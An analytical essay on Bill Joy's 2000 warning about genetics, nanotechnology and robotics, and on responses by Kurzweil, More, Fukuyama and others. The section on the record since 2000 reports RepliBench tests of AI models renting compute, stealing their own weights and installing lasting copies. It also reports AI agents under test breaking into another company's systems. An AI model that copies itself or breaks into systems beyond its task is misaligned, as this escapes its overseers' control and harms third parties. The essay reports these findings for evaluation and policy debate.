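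He expected robots to do the same to people through prices. In a completely free market, robot-run industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space. They could use these more profitably than humans could, so they would bid up the price of land and power until people could no longer afford to live. A farmer might earn $500 a year from a field of wheat, while a robot company could earn $50,000 by covering the field with solar panels to power its computers. If the farmer rents the field, the company will outbid her for it, without hostility and perhaps without knowing that she exists.

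If robots were better than humans at everything, humans would still have something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on. An economist might argue that people can always trade with more productive partners. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But after the tractor arrived, horses' work no longer covered the cost of feeding them, even though they could still pull ploughs. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about three million by 1960.

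Unlike horses, however, people own nearly everything. If the farmer owns her field, the robot company has to pay her for it, and she becomes rich. Robots would therefore threaten people without property first, and would threaten everyone only if they could take property or change the law. Moravec proposed taxing the robot industries to prevent this, but his plan did not reassure Joy, because it would require machines far more capable than people to keep obeying laws that people had written.

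Moravec also oversimplifies the history. The exchange of animals took millions of years, many of the southern mammals weren't marsupials, and the large marsupial predators were mostly gone before their northern rivals arrived. Some southern animals did well, and armadillos and opossums now live in the United States. Competition can drive species to extinction, as humans have shown many times, but it does so less often than Moravec implies. None of the northern mammals was as far ahead of its rivals as a superintelligence would be of humans.

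### Self-replication and small groups

Joy began his own argument by comparing GNR technologies with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes rare materials, secret information and large factories, so only a few governments have managed it. Joy argued that GNR would need none of these. He wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them", so individuals or small groups could cause accidents and abuses (quoted in Dixon, 2000, *Manifest Technology*). He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

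Spreading a dangerous ability among many people changes the odds even if nearly all of them are decent. Suppose that nine governments can destroy the world, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any given year. The yearly risk is

1 − 0.999^9 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

Now suppose that 100,000 people can do it, and that each of them is a hundred times less likely to than one of the governments. The yearly risk becomes

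1 − 0.99999^100,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the 100,000 people act independently and that any one of them would succeed, so the second figure is far too high for any real weapon. But the calculation shows why Joy worried more about the number of people than about their character.

Self-replication lets a small group do damage on a large scale. A bomb explodes once, but a virus or a machine that copies itself can start from a single specimen. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous, imagined a replicator that builds a copy of itself in a thousand seconds. Ten hours is long enough for 36 doublings, so one replicator would become

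2^36 ≈ 69 billion.

At that rate the replicators would weigh a tonne in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days. They would run out of raw material long before then, but Drexler feared that tough replicators able to feed on ordinary living matter could consume the biosphere first, which is known as the "gray goo" problem. Joy concluded that we must prevent certain kinds of accident with replicating machines.

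Joy illustrated the danger of genetic engineering with Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist makes a disease that kills selectively. He thought someone might release such a plague by accident, in a war or as an act of terrorism.

A virus or gray goo could endanger humanity without being intelligent at all, let alone superintelligent. Joy's concern about robotics did involve intelligence. He thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be only a small step to a robot species that made improved copies of itself. He was therefore combining a fear of mindless replicators with a fear of machines more intelligent than we are. A person could reasonably hold either fear without the other.

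### People who move into machines

Kurzweil's answer to being overtaken by machines is to join them. Joy argued that joining them would itself be a loss. He doubted that we would still be ourselves, or even human, if we downloaded ourselves into our technology. He thought it far more likely that a robot's existence would not resemble ours in any sense we understand, and he rejected Moravec's hope that robots would be our children.

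Joy claims both that the download wouldn't be me and that it wouldn't be human. If it isn't me, I have died, but if it is me and isn't human, I have survived as something else, much as a caterpillar survives as a butterfly. Joy gives little argument for either claim.

The claim about humanity is the easier one to defend. Much of what people value depends on having one body that can be hurt and will wear out. A soldier's act is courageous because he might die, and parents sit up with a sick child because there is only one of her. Someone who could make backups and edit his own desires would have little use for courage, and promises might mean less to him if he could delete the wish to keep them. But people already live rich human lives after losing the use of almost their entire bodies, and an uploaded person might keep her old attachments as long as she wanted.

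Even if Joy is right, downloading endangers the species only if almost everyone does it. If a million people downloaded themselves, eight billion would remain. Joy needs Moravec's argument about competition to explain why the rest would have to follow or die out. Hillis, a computer designer and friend whom Joy consulted, thought the change would come gradually and people would get used to it. He had said he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Joy didn't find this comforting, since people can also get used to things that harm them.

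### Two estimates of extinction

Joy cites two estimates of the risk of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil thought we had a "better than even chance" of surviving. The two estimates are compatible, since a 70 per cent chance of survival is better than even.

Leslie's figure of 30 per cent comes from *The End of the World* (1996), where he surveys dangers such as nuclear war, disease and runaway technology and judges the risk over the next five centuries. Joy omits the time span, so his readers could easily think the risk is more immediate than Leslie did. If the risk were spread evenly, 30 per cent over 500 years would be about 7 per cent per century.

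In a note, Joy adds that Leslie's figure would be much higher if we accepted the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose that the final total will be either 200 billion, because we die out fairly soon, or 200 trillion, because we spread through space. If I think of myself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, I am a thousand times more likely to find myself at any particular early position in the smaller population. Starting from Leslie's 30 per cent, the chance of an early end becomes

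(0.3 × 1,000) / (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7) ≈ 99.8 per cent.

The argument depends almost entirely on whether I should think of myself as a random draw, and philosophers still disagree about that. It also multiplies whatever risk we started with, without singling out robots or viruses, so we can't use it to judge whether Joy picked the right dangers.

Kurzweil's estimate has even less support. Joy reports no calculation behind it, only Kurzweil's remark that people have always accused him of being an optimist.

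Neither figure is very reliable, but Joy made a telling comparison with the first atomic test in 1945. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. In Joy's account, they went ahead after a calculation lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million. Leslie's figure is 100,000 times as large. Even if he overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 100 times the one that worried the physicists.

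### The record since 2000

In another passage that Dixon quotes, Joy expected the mass-produced computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as a PC bought in 2000. That is about 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months. The forecast has held up well. Joy's rate implies a gain of about 4,100 times between 2005 and 2023, and Kurzweil reports a gain of 11,200 times. But Joy was wrong about the method. He expected silicon chips to reach their limits in about 2010 and circuits made of single molecules to take over, but manufacturers kept shrinking silicon transistors and put thousands of simple processors on one chip.

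Joy's predictions about nanotechnology have held up much less well. Dixon also quotes his prediction that the breakthrough leading to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. That period ended in 2020 without the breakthrough, and nobody has built anything that could turn into gray goo. Drexler himself played down the danger in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need to contain any device that could copy itself or survive outside. Somebody could still deliberately build a free-living replicator, but it would be hard to do and have no obvious commercial use.

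In biology, Joy was right that rare materials would not be the obstacle. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University announced that they had made poliovirus from a published genetic sequence and pieces of DNA ordered by mail. In 2017 a small Canadian team revealed that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. But both teams were trained virologists with good laboratories, whereas Joy had said that knowledge alone would be enough.

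Hong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet-only group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

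So knowledge was not enough for most people. Someone who has read how to keep cells alive may still contaminate the dish, and an AI model advising her through a screen can't detect that she is handling the pipette badly. But with only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the rare people who succeed, and those are the people Joy worried about. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at teaching. It is also troubling that five novices succeeded using only the internet.

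Joy considered software the smallest part of the problem. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks and knew that programs could copy themselves out of control, but he wrote that at worst they disabled a machine or took down a network. What alarmed him was self-replication in the physical world. But an AI system that could copy itself would be more dangerous than these programs, because each copy could also plan, earn money and look for more computers.

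The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested how close AI models are to replicating themselves. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divides self-replication into getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on other machines, and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 families of tasks when given ten attempts at each. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat. In December 2025 it reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

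These tests measure ability in a controlled setting, and a model that passes each step separately may fail to complete them all in a row. If a plan has four steps and each works 60 per cent of the time, the whole plan works 13 per cent of the time. Copying would also be slower than in Drexler's example, because a large model needs expensive computers, which it can rent or steal but can't make from leaves and soil. Still, the results bring together Joy's two fears, replication and superior intelligence, and show faster progress than anyone has made towards gray goo.

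Weak software security would make this kind of spread easier. In the oral history, Joy complained that computer scientists had never accepted the need for safe software and had no equivalent of the building codes that protect Californians from earthquakes. The lecturer in OpenAI's essay describes frontier AI systems finding serious vulnerabilities in the internet's core infrastructure, and engineers hurrying to fix them before criminals could exploit them.

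### Joy's later views

Joy proposed giving up some kinds of research, and for months after his *Wired* essay he gave at least one talk a week on the subject. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes a later TED talk in which he considers how technology could help with education, the environment and pandemics, but says that none of this answers the essay, since "you can't solve a problem with the management of technology with more technology."

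By 2011 Joy described the essay more narrowly. He told the Computer History Museum that it had been about terrorism by a small number of individuals, and he mentioned the attacks of September 2001, in which a few people had used airliners to kill thousands. He also talked about an engineered virus and about the nuclear accident in Japan, where engineers had tried for three weeks to stabilise the reactors without success. He didn't mention intelligent machines when he explained what the essay had been about, and the one of its four arguments that he still defended doesn't depend on them.

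Joy thought the issues in the essay "still bear down on us", but climate change now seemed almost more pressing to him, and he was investing in renewable energy. He told the museum that he preferred to work on solutions because he wasn't very good at policy and found it depressing. He seems to have published nothing comparable to the essay about the AI systems of the 2020s.

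## Joy and Kurzweil on giving up dangerous research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed a remedy for these dangers that he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but thought that giving up whole fields would make them worse.

### Why Joy rejected shields

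Joy first considered two other ways to survive. People could leave Earth, but most would have to stay behind, and those who left might take the danger with them. Engineers could instead build a shield against each technology. Joy's example of a bad shield was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. If 3 per cent of 10,000 warheads got through, 300 cities could be destroyed. Letting even a few through is more dangerous when the weapon copies itself, because one remaining copy can make more.

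Drexler had proposed protecting the biosphere from runaway nanotechnology with an immune system of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might malfunction, as immune systems do, and attack the biosphere itself. He expected defenses against robots and engineered organisms to be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

Kurzweil answered in his 2005 book that nobody would choose to live without an immune system for fear of autoimmune disease. But evolution tested immune systems on countless animals, and each failure killed only one of them. Drexler's immune system of protective machines would have to be tested on the only biosphere we have. Kurzweil seems to have recognized this problem. In an imaginary conversation in the book, Charles Darwin points out that a hacker could make the protective machines multiply without end, and Kurzweil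 replies only that we will have to be careful.

Joy's examples don't rule out every defence, though. A vaccine or an air filter can fail, but it can't consume the biosphere.

### What relinquishment would involve

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions, which President Nixon announced in 1969. According to Joy, the United States realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so a country that invented them would be arming its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned the decision into international law, and Joy hoped that countries would get into the habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

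Joy knew that giving up research would be harder with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) than with nuclear weapons. After 1945, governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well and detect bomb tests by their radioactivity, but an American plan to put nuclear work under international control still failed at the United Nations. Companies develop GNR for profit, and there is no clear line between its peaceful and military uses.

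Joy therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He argued that checking gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. A laboratory that grows influenza for a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one that grows it for an attack, so an inspector would have to read the records as well as look at the incubators. Companies would fear for their trade secrets, so Joy suggested new protections for intellectual property. He also expected people to resist the loss of privacy and freedom. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal risk.

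Joy did not list the research he wanted to stop. He was not against all genetic engineering, since he accepted that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took care. But a reader who wanted to comply would not know which experiments in robotics or nanotechnology to abandon.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people, many of them employed by Biopreparat, a weapons organisation disguised as a civilian one, worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Joy's essay mentions none of this, although his source for the American decision was a talk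 by Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had led the investigation in Sverdlovsk.

The American example did not even persuade the Soviet scientists that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, said he had long believed the Americans were cheating too. A country that gives up a weapon without letting others check may not be believed.

This is strong evidence against relying on promises, but weaker evidence against Joy's plan, because the 1972 convention provided no inspectors. Diplomats were trying to add inspections when Joy wrote, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The chemical convention does have inspectors, and they have helped a great deal, though they did not catch everyone. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, but Syria went on using chemical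 weapons after it joined in 2013.

Joy's faith in whistle-blowers also seems more justified in hindsight. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. Western governments learned more from him than they had through the convention.

The precedent does not support giving up knowledge, because the United States stopped making biological weapons but continued research in microbiology, including the study of dangerous diseases to defend against them. It also had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little that its generals needed. A company that abandoned a profitable kind of AI would sacrifice much more.

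### Kurzweil's case against broad bans

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepts most of Joy's warning. He says that he often ends up defending Joy against critics who think the technologies are impossible. But he objects to Joy's remedy of giving up dangerous research for three reasons.

Kurzweil argues that the benefits and dangers come from the same knowledge. The techniques that might produce a deadly virus also produce human insulin and may help to cure cancer. He quotes "one observer", who argues that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computer science, so society can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. He then reveals that the observer is Kaczynski, as he had done in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where the revelation startled Joy. Kaczynski wanted to give up all of modern technology, whereas Kurzweil thinks the benefits are worth the risks.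 Kurzweil adds that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it consists of countless separate efforts to make things smaller.

Giving up a whole field would mean losing useful research, but individual dangerous projects are often easier to separate from useful ones. A cancer researcher may need to know how viruses enter cells without needing to make smallpox more contagious. If every dangerous project were inseparable from a useful one, Kurzweil's own narrower proposals would fail too.

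He also argues that a ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. In his 2005 book he adds that only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce a broad ban, and that even this would probably fail. The Foresight Institute similarly argues in its nanotechnology guidelines that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective could leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

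Whether that would matter depends on how much work remains when the ban begins. Suppose that 10,000 researchers work in a field and all but one obey the ban. If a dangerous invention needs another 10,000 years of one person's work, the whole field could have finished it in a year, but the cheat could not finish it in a lifetime. If it needs only five more years of one person's work, the cheat finishes in five years, and nobody else has been developing a defence. Joy warned that the last chance to assert control was approaching fast, and this calculation supports him because a ban may work if it comes early but make things worse if it comes late.

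Finally, Kurzweil argues that people with cancer would go on dying while researchers did not pursue possible treatments, and that a country that gave up technological progress would be committing "economic suicide".

In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the two men reject Joy's proposal for almost opposite reasons. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, thought that people were too bad at predicting technology to know what they should give up. He also found it reassuring that the ratio of good to evil uses of technology follows the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same. But a constant ratio is not very reassuring if one evil person can kill ten people in one century and ten million in the next.

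### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil favours some relinquishment. He writes that he and Joy both want technology to progress but disagree about the "granularity" of what people should give up. Broad relinquishment means abandoning a whole field, such as nanotechnology, while fine-grained relinquishment means abandoning only particular devices or experiments within a field. Kurzweil's main example of the second kind is a Foresight rule that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment.

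Foresight, which Drexler founded, had held a workshop on such rules in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay appeared. Under the fourth version of the rules, developers should design molecular factories without self-replicating machines. If somebody does build such a machine, it should need materials or energy that exist only where people supply them, and it should store its design in a code that any copying error would ruin, so that it could never evolve. Professionals rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each of eight guidelines, but nobody checks the answers. Foresight was encouraged by the American rules on genetic engineering of the 1970s, because privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review even though they didn't have to.

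A further safeguard is the broadcast architecture, which the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle devised. A bacterium carries both the machinery and the instructions for making another bacterium, but Merkle's replicator has only the machinery and a receiver. A central computer sends it instructions, which it carries out as they arrive. If the transmission stops, the replicator stops too, so one that escaped from the factory could not reproduce.

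Kurzweil says that this design is impossible in biology. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, say that living cells already use it, because the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. Both claims make sense because a ribosome depends on instructions from the nucleus, but a whole cell carries its own nucleus and can multiply without outside instructions. Kurzweil hopes that engineers will eventually replace the nucleus with a tiny computer that receives instructions by radio, and that doctors could then stop a cancer by withholding those instructions.

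In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) describes the broadcast architecture as one of several layers of protection. Another is to make the replicator depend on an exotic fuel, much as people depend on vitamins. But he concedes that sophisticated terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that survive in the wild.

Kurzweil had conceded as much in his 2005 book. The replicator is supposed to discard its instructions after using them, but an attacker could alter it to keep them and pass them to its copies. If the designers gave it too little memory to hold the full instructions, the attacker could add more. Encryption might not help for long either, and he recalls how easily people had broken the copy protection on music files. The broadcast architecture therefore protects well against accidents but poorly against sabotage.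 Kurzweil admits that it would also fail against a machine intelligent enough to find a way around it.

Kurzweil's answer to deliberate attacks is to build defences faster than others build weapons. CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as saying that GNR "cannot be stopped" and that "this is a race, and there is no alternative." In his 2005 book he recommends spending tens of billions of dollars a year on defence, beginning with antiviral drugs. He also wants new medicines approved faster, because safety rules delay those developing treatments but do not delay terrorists.

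### Are computer viruses a good test?

Kurzweil cites computer viruses as evidence that defence can win. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, programmers developed something like an immune system, with software that detects new viruses and updates that spread quickly. Kurzweil estimates that the damage from viruses is less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit we get from computers, though he gives no calculation.

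The estimate may well be right. The NotPetya attack of 2017, among the most destructive cyberattacks ever, cost about $10 billion according to the White House, a tiny amount compared with the value of the world's computers. But the average of past damage is little help in judging a danger whose worst case is extinction. A computer network survives the one attack in 1,000 that defenders fail to stop, because technicians can restore the files from backups, but humanity could not recover from an attack that killed everyone.

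Biological defences are also slower than software defences. A company can send a software update to millions of machines in a day. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised their first vaccine against it that December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but more than a million people had already died.

Kurzweil expects the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thinks this strengthens his case. He argues that fewer people would be willing to release something deadly and that defenders would try harder to stop it. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the response would arrive in time. COVID-19 spread worldwide even though governments tried very hard to stop it.

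### More, and Brown and Duguid

The philosopher Max More went further than Kurzweil. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argues that relinquishment is unworkable and unethical. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promise wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible countries stopped, they would be disarming themselves while irresponsible ones continued. More accepts fine-grained rules for those willing to follow them, but he expects reckless developers to ignore these too, so he wants open societies to develop the technologies faster.

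More's ethical argument is about people who are already dying. He calls ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and says that delaying a cure makes us complicit in it. Bostrom later developed this argument mathematically. It has force, because many people would die if a treatment that works were delayed by a decade. But ageing leaves each generation's children and grandchildren alive, and the extinction that Joy feared would kill them too. More also says that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved our chances of survival, because he values knowledge and progress above mere survival. He is free to take that risk for himself, but a runaway replicator would also kill people who had never agreed to it.

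John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought that Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recall that people in the 1950s expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified food was meeting similar resistance. Consumers organised boycotts, and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. In their view, Joy was wrong to say that nothing could slow technology, because people had slowed both of these without a global plan to relinquish them.

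A year later, Brown and Duguid (2001) developed the argument further in *Don't Count Society Out*, which compares Joy with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun the food supply. By their account, Malthus's figures implied a population 256 times as large by 2000, but it grew only sixfold. They also warn that exaggerated fears do damage, as Malthus's did by helping to justify harsh treatment of the poor. They think a scientist's personal refusal to do dangerous research is a weak remedy for such a large threat, and they put more trust in institutions and in laboratories that watch one another.

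Brown and Duguid's examples are encouraging, but nuclear power plants and modified crops are easy to see and easy to boycott. Protests did not stop governments from building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and for years Biopreparat kept its work secret from most of the world's biologists. Brown and Duguid were also too confident about computers. They saw no reason to worry about robots yet because computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language ability and common sense of a five-year-old, which is no longer true.

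They make a better point when they argue that Malthus helped to prevent the future he predicted, because people who hear a warning can act on it. If so, society's ability to slow dangerous technology is no reason to ignore Joy, since warnings like his help persuade people to use it.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which killed about 50 million people. The American government put the full genome in GenBank, a public database, and the journal *Science* had made this a condition of publication. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) quotes Kurzweil's demand that the government take immediate steps to remove the data. Eight days later he and Joy made their case together in *The New York Times*.

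Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, call publishing the virus's genome extremely foolish. They argue that the genome is more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because someone who has the genome doesn't need plutonium, and because an infectious virus could kill tens of millions of people, whereas a bomb in a modern city might kill one million. They propose that scientists publish particular findings, such as which mutation may have made the virus so deadly, and share the complete sequence only with colleagues who can keep it secure. They also call for international agreements to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

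Each had moved towards the other's position. Kurzweil was asking scientists to withhold knowledge, and Joy was asking for an enormous defense. The article's proposal is a good example of fine-grained relinquishment, because it would have restricted one genetic sequence and left the rest of influenza research alone.

Opposing publication of the 1918 flu genome is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's other views. In a book published only weeks earlier, he credited the success against computer viruses to responsible programmers' access to the knowledge they needed. Influenza researchers could say the same about the genome. The sequence stayed online, nobody is known to have used it as a weapon, and researchers later found that the vaccine against the 2009 pandemic protected mice from the 1918 virus. This shows that secrecy has drawbacks, even when it covers only a single genome, but it doesn't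 prove that publication was wise, since taking a risk can be foolish even if it turns out well.

### Bans and pauses since 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The ban is close to Joy's broad version because it would apply to everyone and forbid an entire goal of research. But it would not cover other kinds of AI and could be lifted, whereas Joy set no conditions for resuming the forbidden research.

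A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a draft treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of AI training runs, tracked AI chips and banned research that brought superintelligence closer. This is the recent proposal most like Joy's, because it combines limits on knowledge with inspections. Governments are far from adopting it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

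Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to use GNR, which would make a ban very hard to enforce. He did not foresee that training the most capable AI models would take huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The draft relies on this need for hardware, since inspectors could count chips much as they now monitor uranium. The same need weakens Kurzweil's argument that a ban would drive research underground, at least for now. If better methods let people train the same models on far fewer chips, hiding the work would become easier.

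The AI companies' own pauses have been much narrower. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company then paused one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that type until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After further incidents, OpenAI paused again in September and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

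Kurzweil accepts pauses of this kind. In his 2005 book he says that targeted, temporary moratoriums may sometimes be necessary, and he praises the one that geneticists observed before they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. But that moratorium covered a whole field, whereas a company's pause does not stop its competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to address this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. His plan is broader than Kurzweil's moratoriums because it could slow the whole frontier of AI. Unlike Joy, however, he would not put any knowledge off limits. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

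Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy applies More's argument about disarming the responsible. Under it, Anthropic is least likely to stop when the race is close. Joy had called an arms race perhaps the greatest risk, because it is so hard to end one once it has begun.

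## Fukuyama: changing human nature would undermine equal rights

Fukuyama argues that people have equal rights because they share a human nature. He thinks the case for treating everyone as equals would weaken if technology changed this nature in some people. The danger could come from safe treatments that people choose for good reasons, without an accident, a terrorist or a hostile machine. Joy also worried that humans might divide into unequal species, but most of his essay is about things that could kill us.

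Fukuyama made his case at length in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) and in two pages for *Foreign Policy* in 2004. The magazine had asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would pose the greatest threat to human welfare if people embraced it. Fukuyama, then a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, chose transhumanism, as Bostrom (2004) recounts in his reply, *Transhumanism*.

### The argument from equality

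Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, starts from the American Declaration of Independence. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, he did not include women or black people, and the most serious political fights in American history have been over who counts as fully human. Advanced societies slowly accepted that being human is enough to entitle someone to equal political and legal rights. Fukuyama argues that this idea rests on the belief that we all have an essence that "dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence".

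In the book he calls this essence Factor X. It is what remains of a person once we set aside everything accidental, such as skin colour, looks, class, sex, culture and even natural talent, and it entitles everyone who has it to a minimum of respect. His argument then runs:

1. People have equal rights because they all share Factor X.
2. Enhancement would alter Factor X, or would leave some people with it and others with something else.
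3. If people no longer shared Factor X, they would lose their reason for granting one another equal rights.
4. Enhancement therefore threatens equal rights.

Fukuyama doesn't spell out the third premise in the 2004 essay, but his conclusion depends on it. He phrases that conclusion as two questions, asking what rights enhanced people will claim and what rights they will possess compared with those left behind. He also asks whether others would have to follow once some people had moved ahead. Most people in the poorest countries would probably not have the choice.

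Fukuyama makes the same point by citing Jefferson's last letter, in which Jefferson wrote that most people were not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few born booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama asks what will happen to political rights once we can breed people of both kinds.

The second premise covers both changes that reach everyone and changes that reach only some people. Suppose that every child born after 2050 receives the same safe change, which doubles their memory. These children are as equal to one another as we are. Their parents are at a disadvantage, but only for a generation or two. The argument from equality therefore applies when a change reaches only some people. To object to a change that everyone receives, Fukuyama needs to show that it would damage something good in human life.

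### Factor X and the package of traits

In a review of the book, The Christian Century lists the components of Factor X as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions, and finds the list thin because it leaves out faith, hope and love. Fukuyama thinks Factor X consists of all the listed qualities together in a whole human being, rather than any one of them alone. A baby can't yet reason or speak, but he thinks its genetic endowment to become a whole human being is enough.

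Fukuyama doesn't base the idea on religion. In *Sorry Our Souls Just Died* (2002), an extract from the book, he acknowledges the Christian belief that God made people in his image, but denies that Aldous Huxley or C. S. Lewis thought religion was the only way to understand what being human means. In Macmillan's extract from *Our Posthuman Future*, he also raises an obvious objection: our emotional responses are accidental by-products of evolution, so why should dignity require us to keep them?

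Fukuyama argues that our values come from human nature. We object to cruelty partly because we feel sympathy for the victim. If an engineer reduced people's capacity for sympathy, those people would also judge the result by a different standard, and might sincerely report that life had improved. This is a good reason to be careful with the emotions that support morality, but not to protect every human trait, since better eyesight, for example, wouldn't change anyone's view of cruelty.

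Fukuyama's other reason for caution is that our good traits depend on our bad ones. In the 2004 essay, he argues that without aggression people couldn't defend themselves, and without feelings of exclusivity they wouldn't be loyal to those close to them. Someone who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Even death helps the species survive and adapt. Changing one key characteristic therefore changes a whole set of linked traits, and nobody can predict the final result.

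Some genetic evidence supports him. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene has some protection against malaria, but a person with two copies has a serious disease, so removing the gene from a population would also remove the protection. Other traits can be changed separately more easily. A few people inherit two broken copies of the PCSK9 gene and have extremely low cholesterol but seem otherwise healthy, and drug companies have copied the effect. Researchers therefore have to study how closely traits depend on one another trait by trait.

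*All Too Human*, a hostile review of the book in In These Times, turns Fukuyama's argument against him. The review argues that if the genome is as fragile and complicated as he says, genetic engineers will never get far with traits such as memory or competitiveness. They would produce people who can't forget anything or who literally never give up, so no superior class would emerge to threaten equality.

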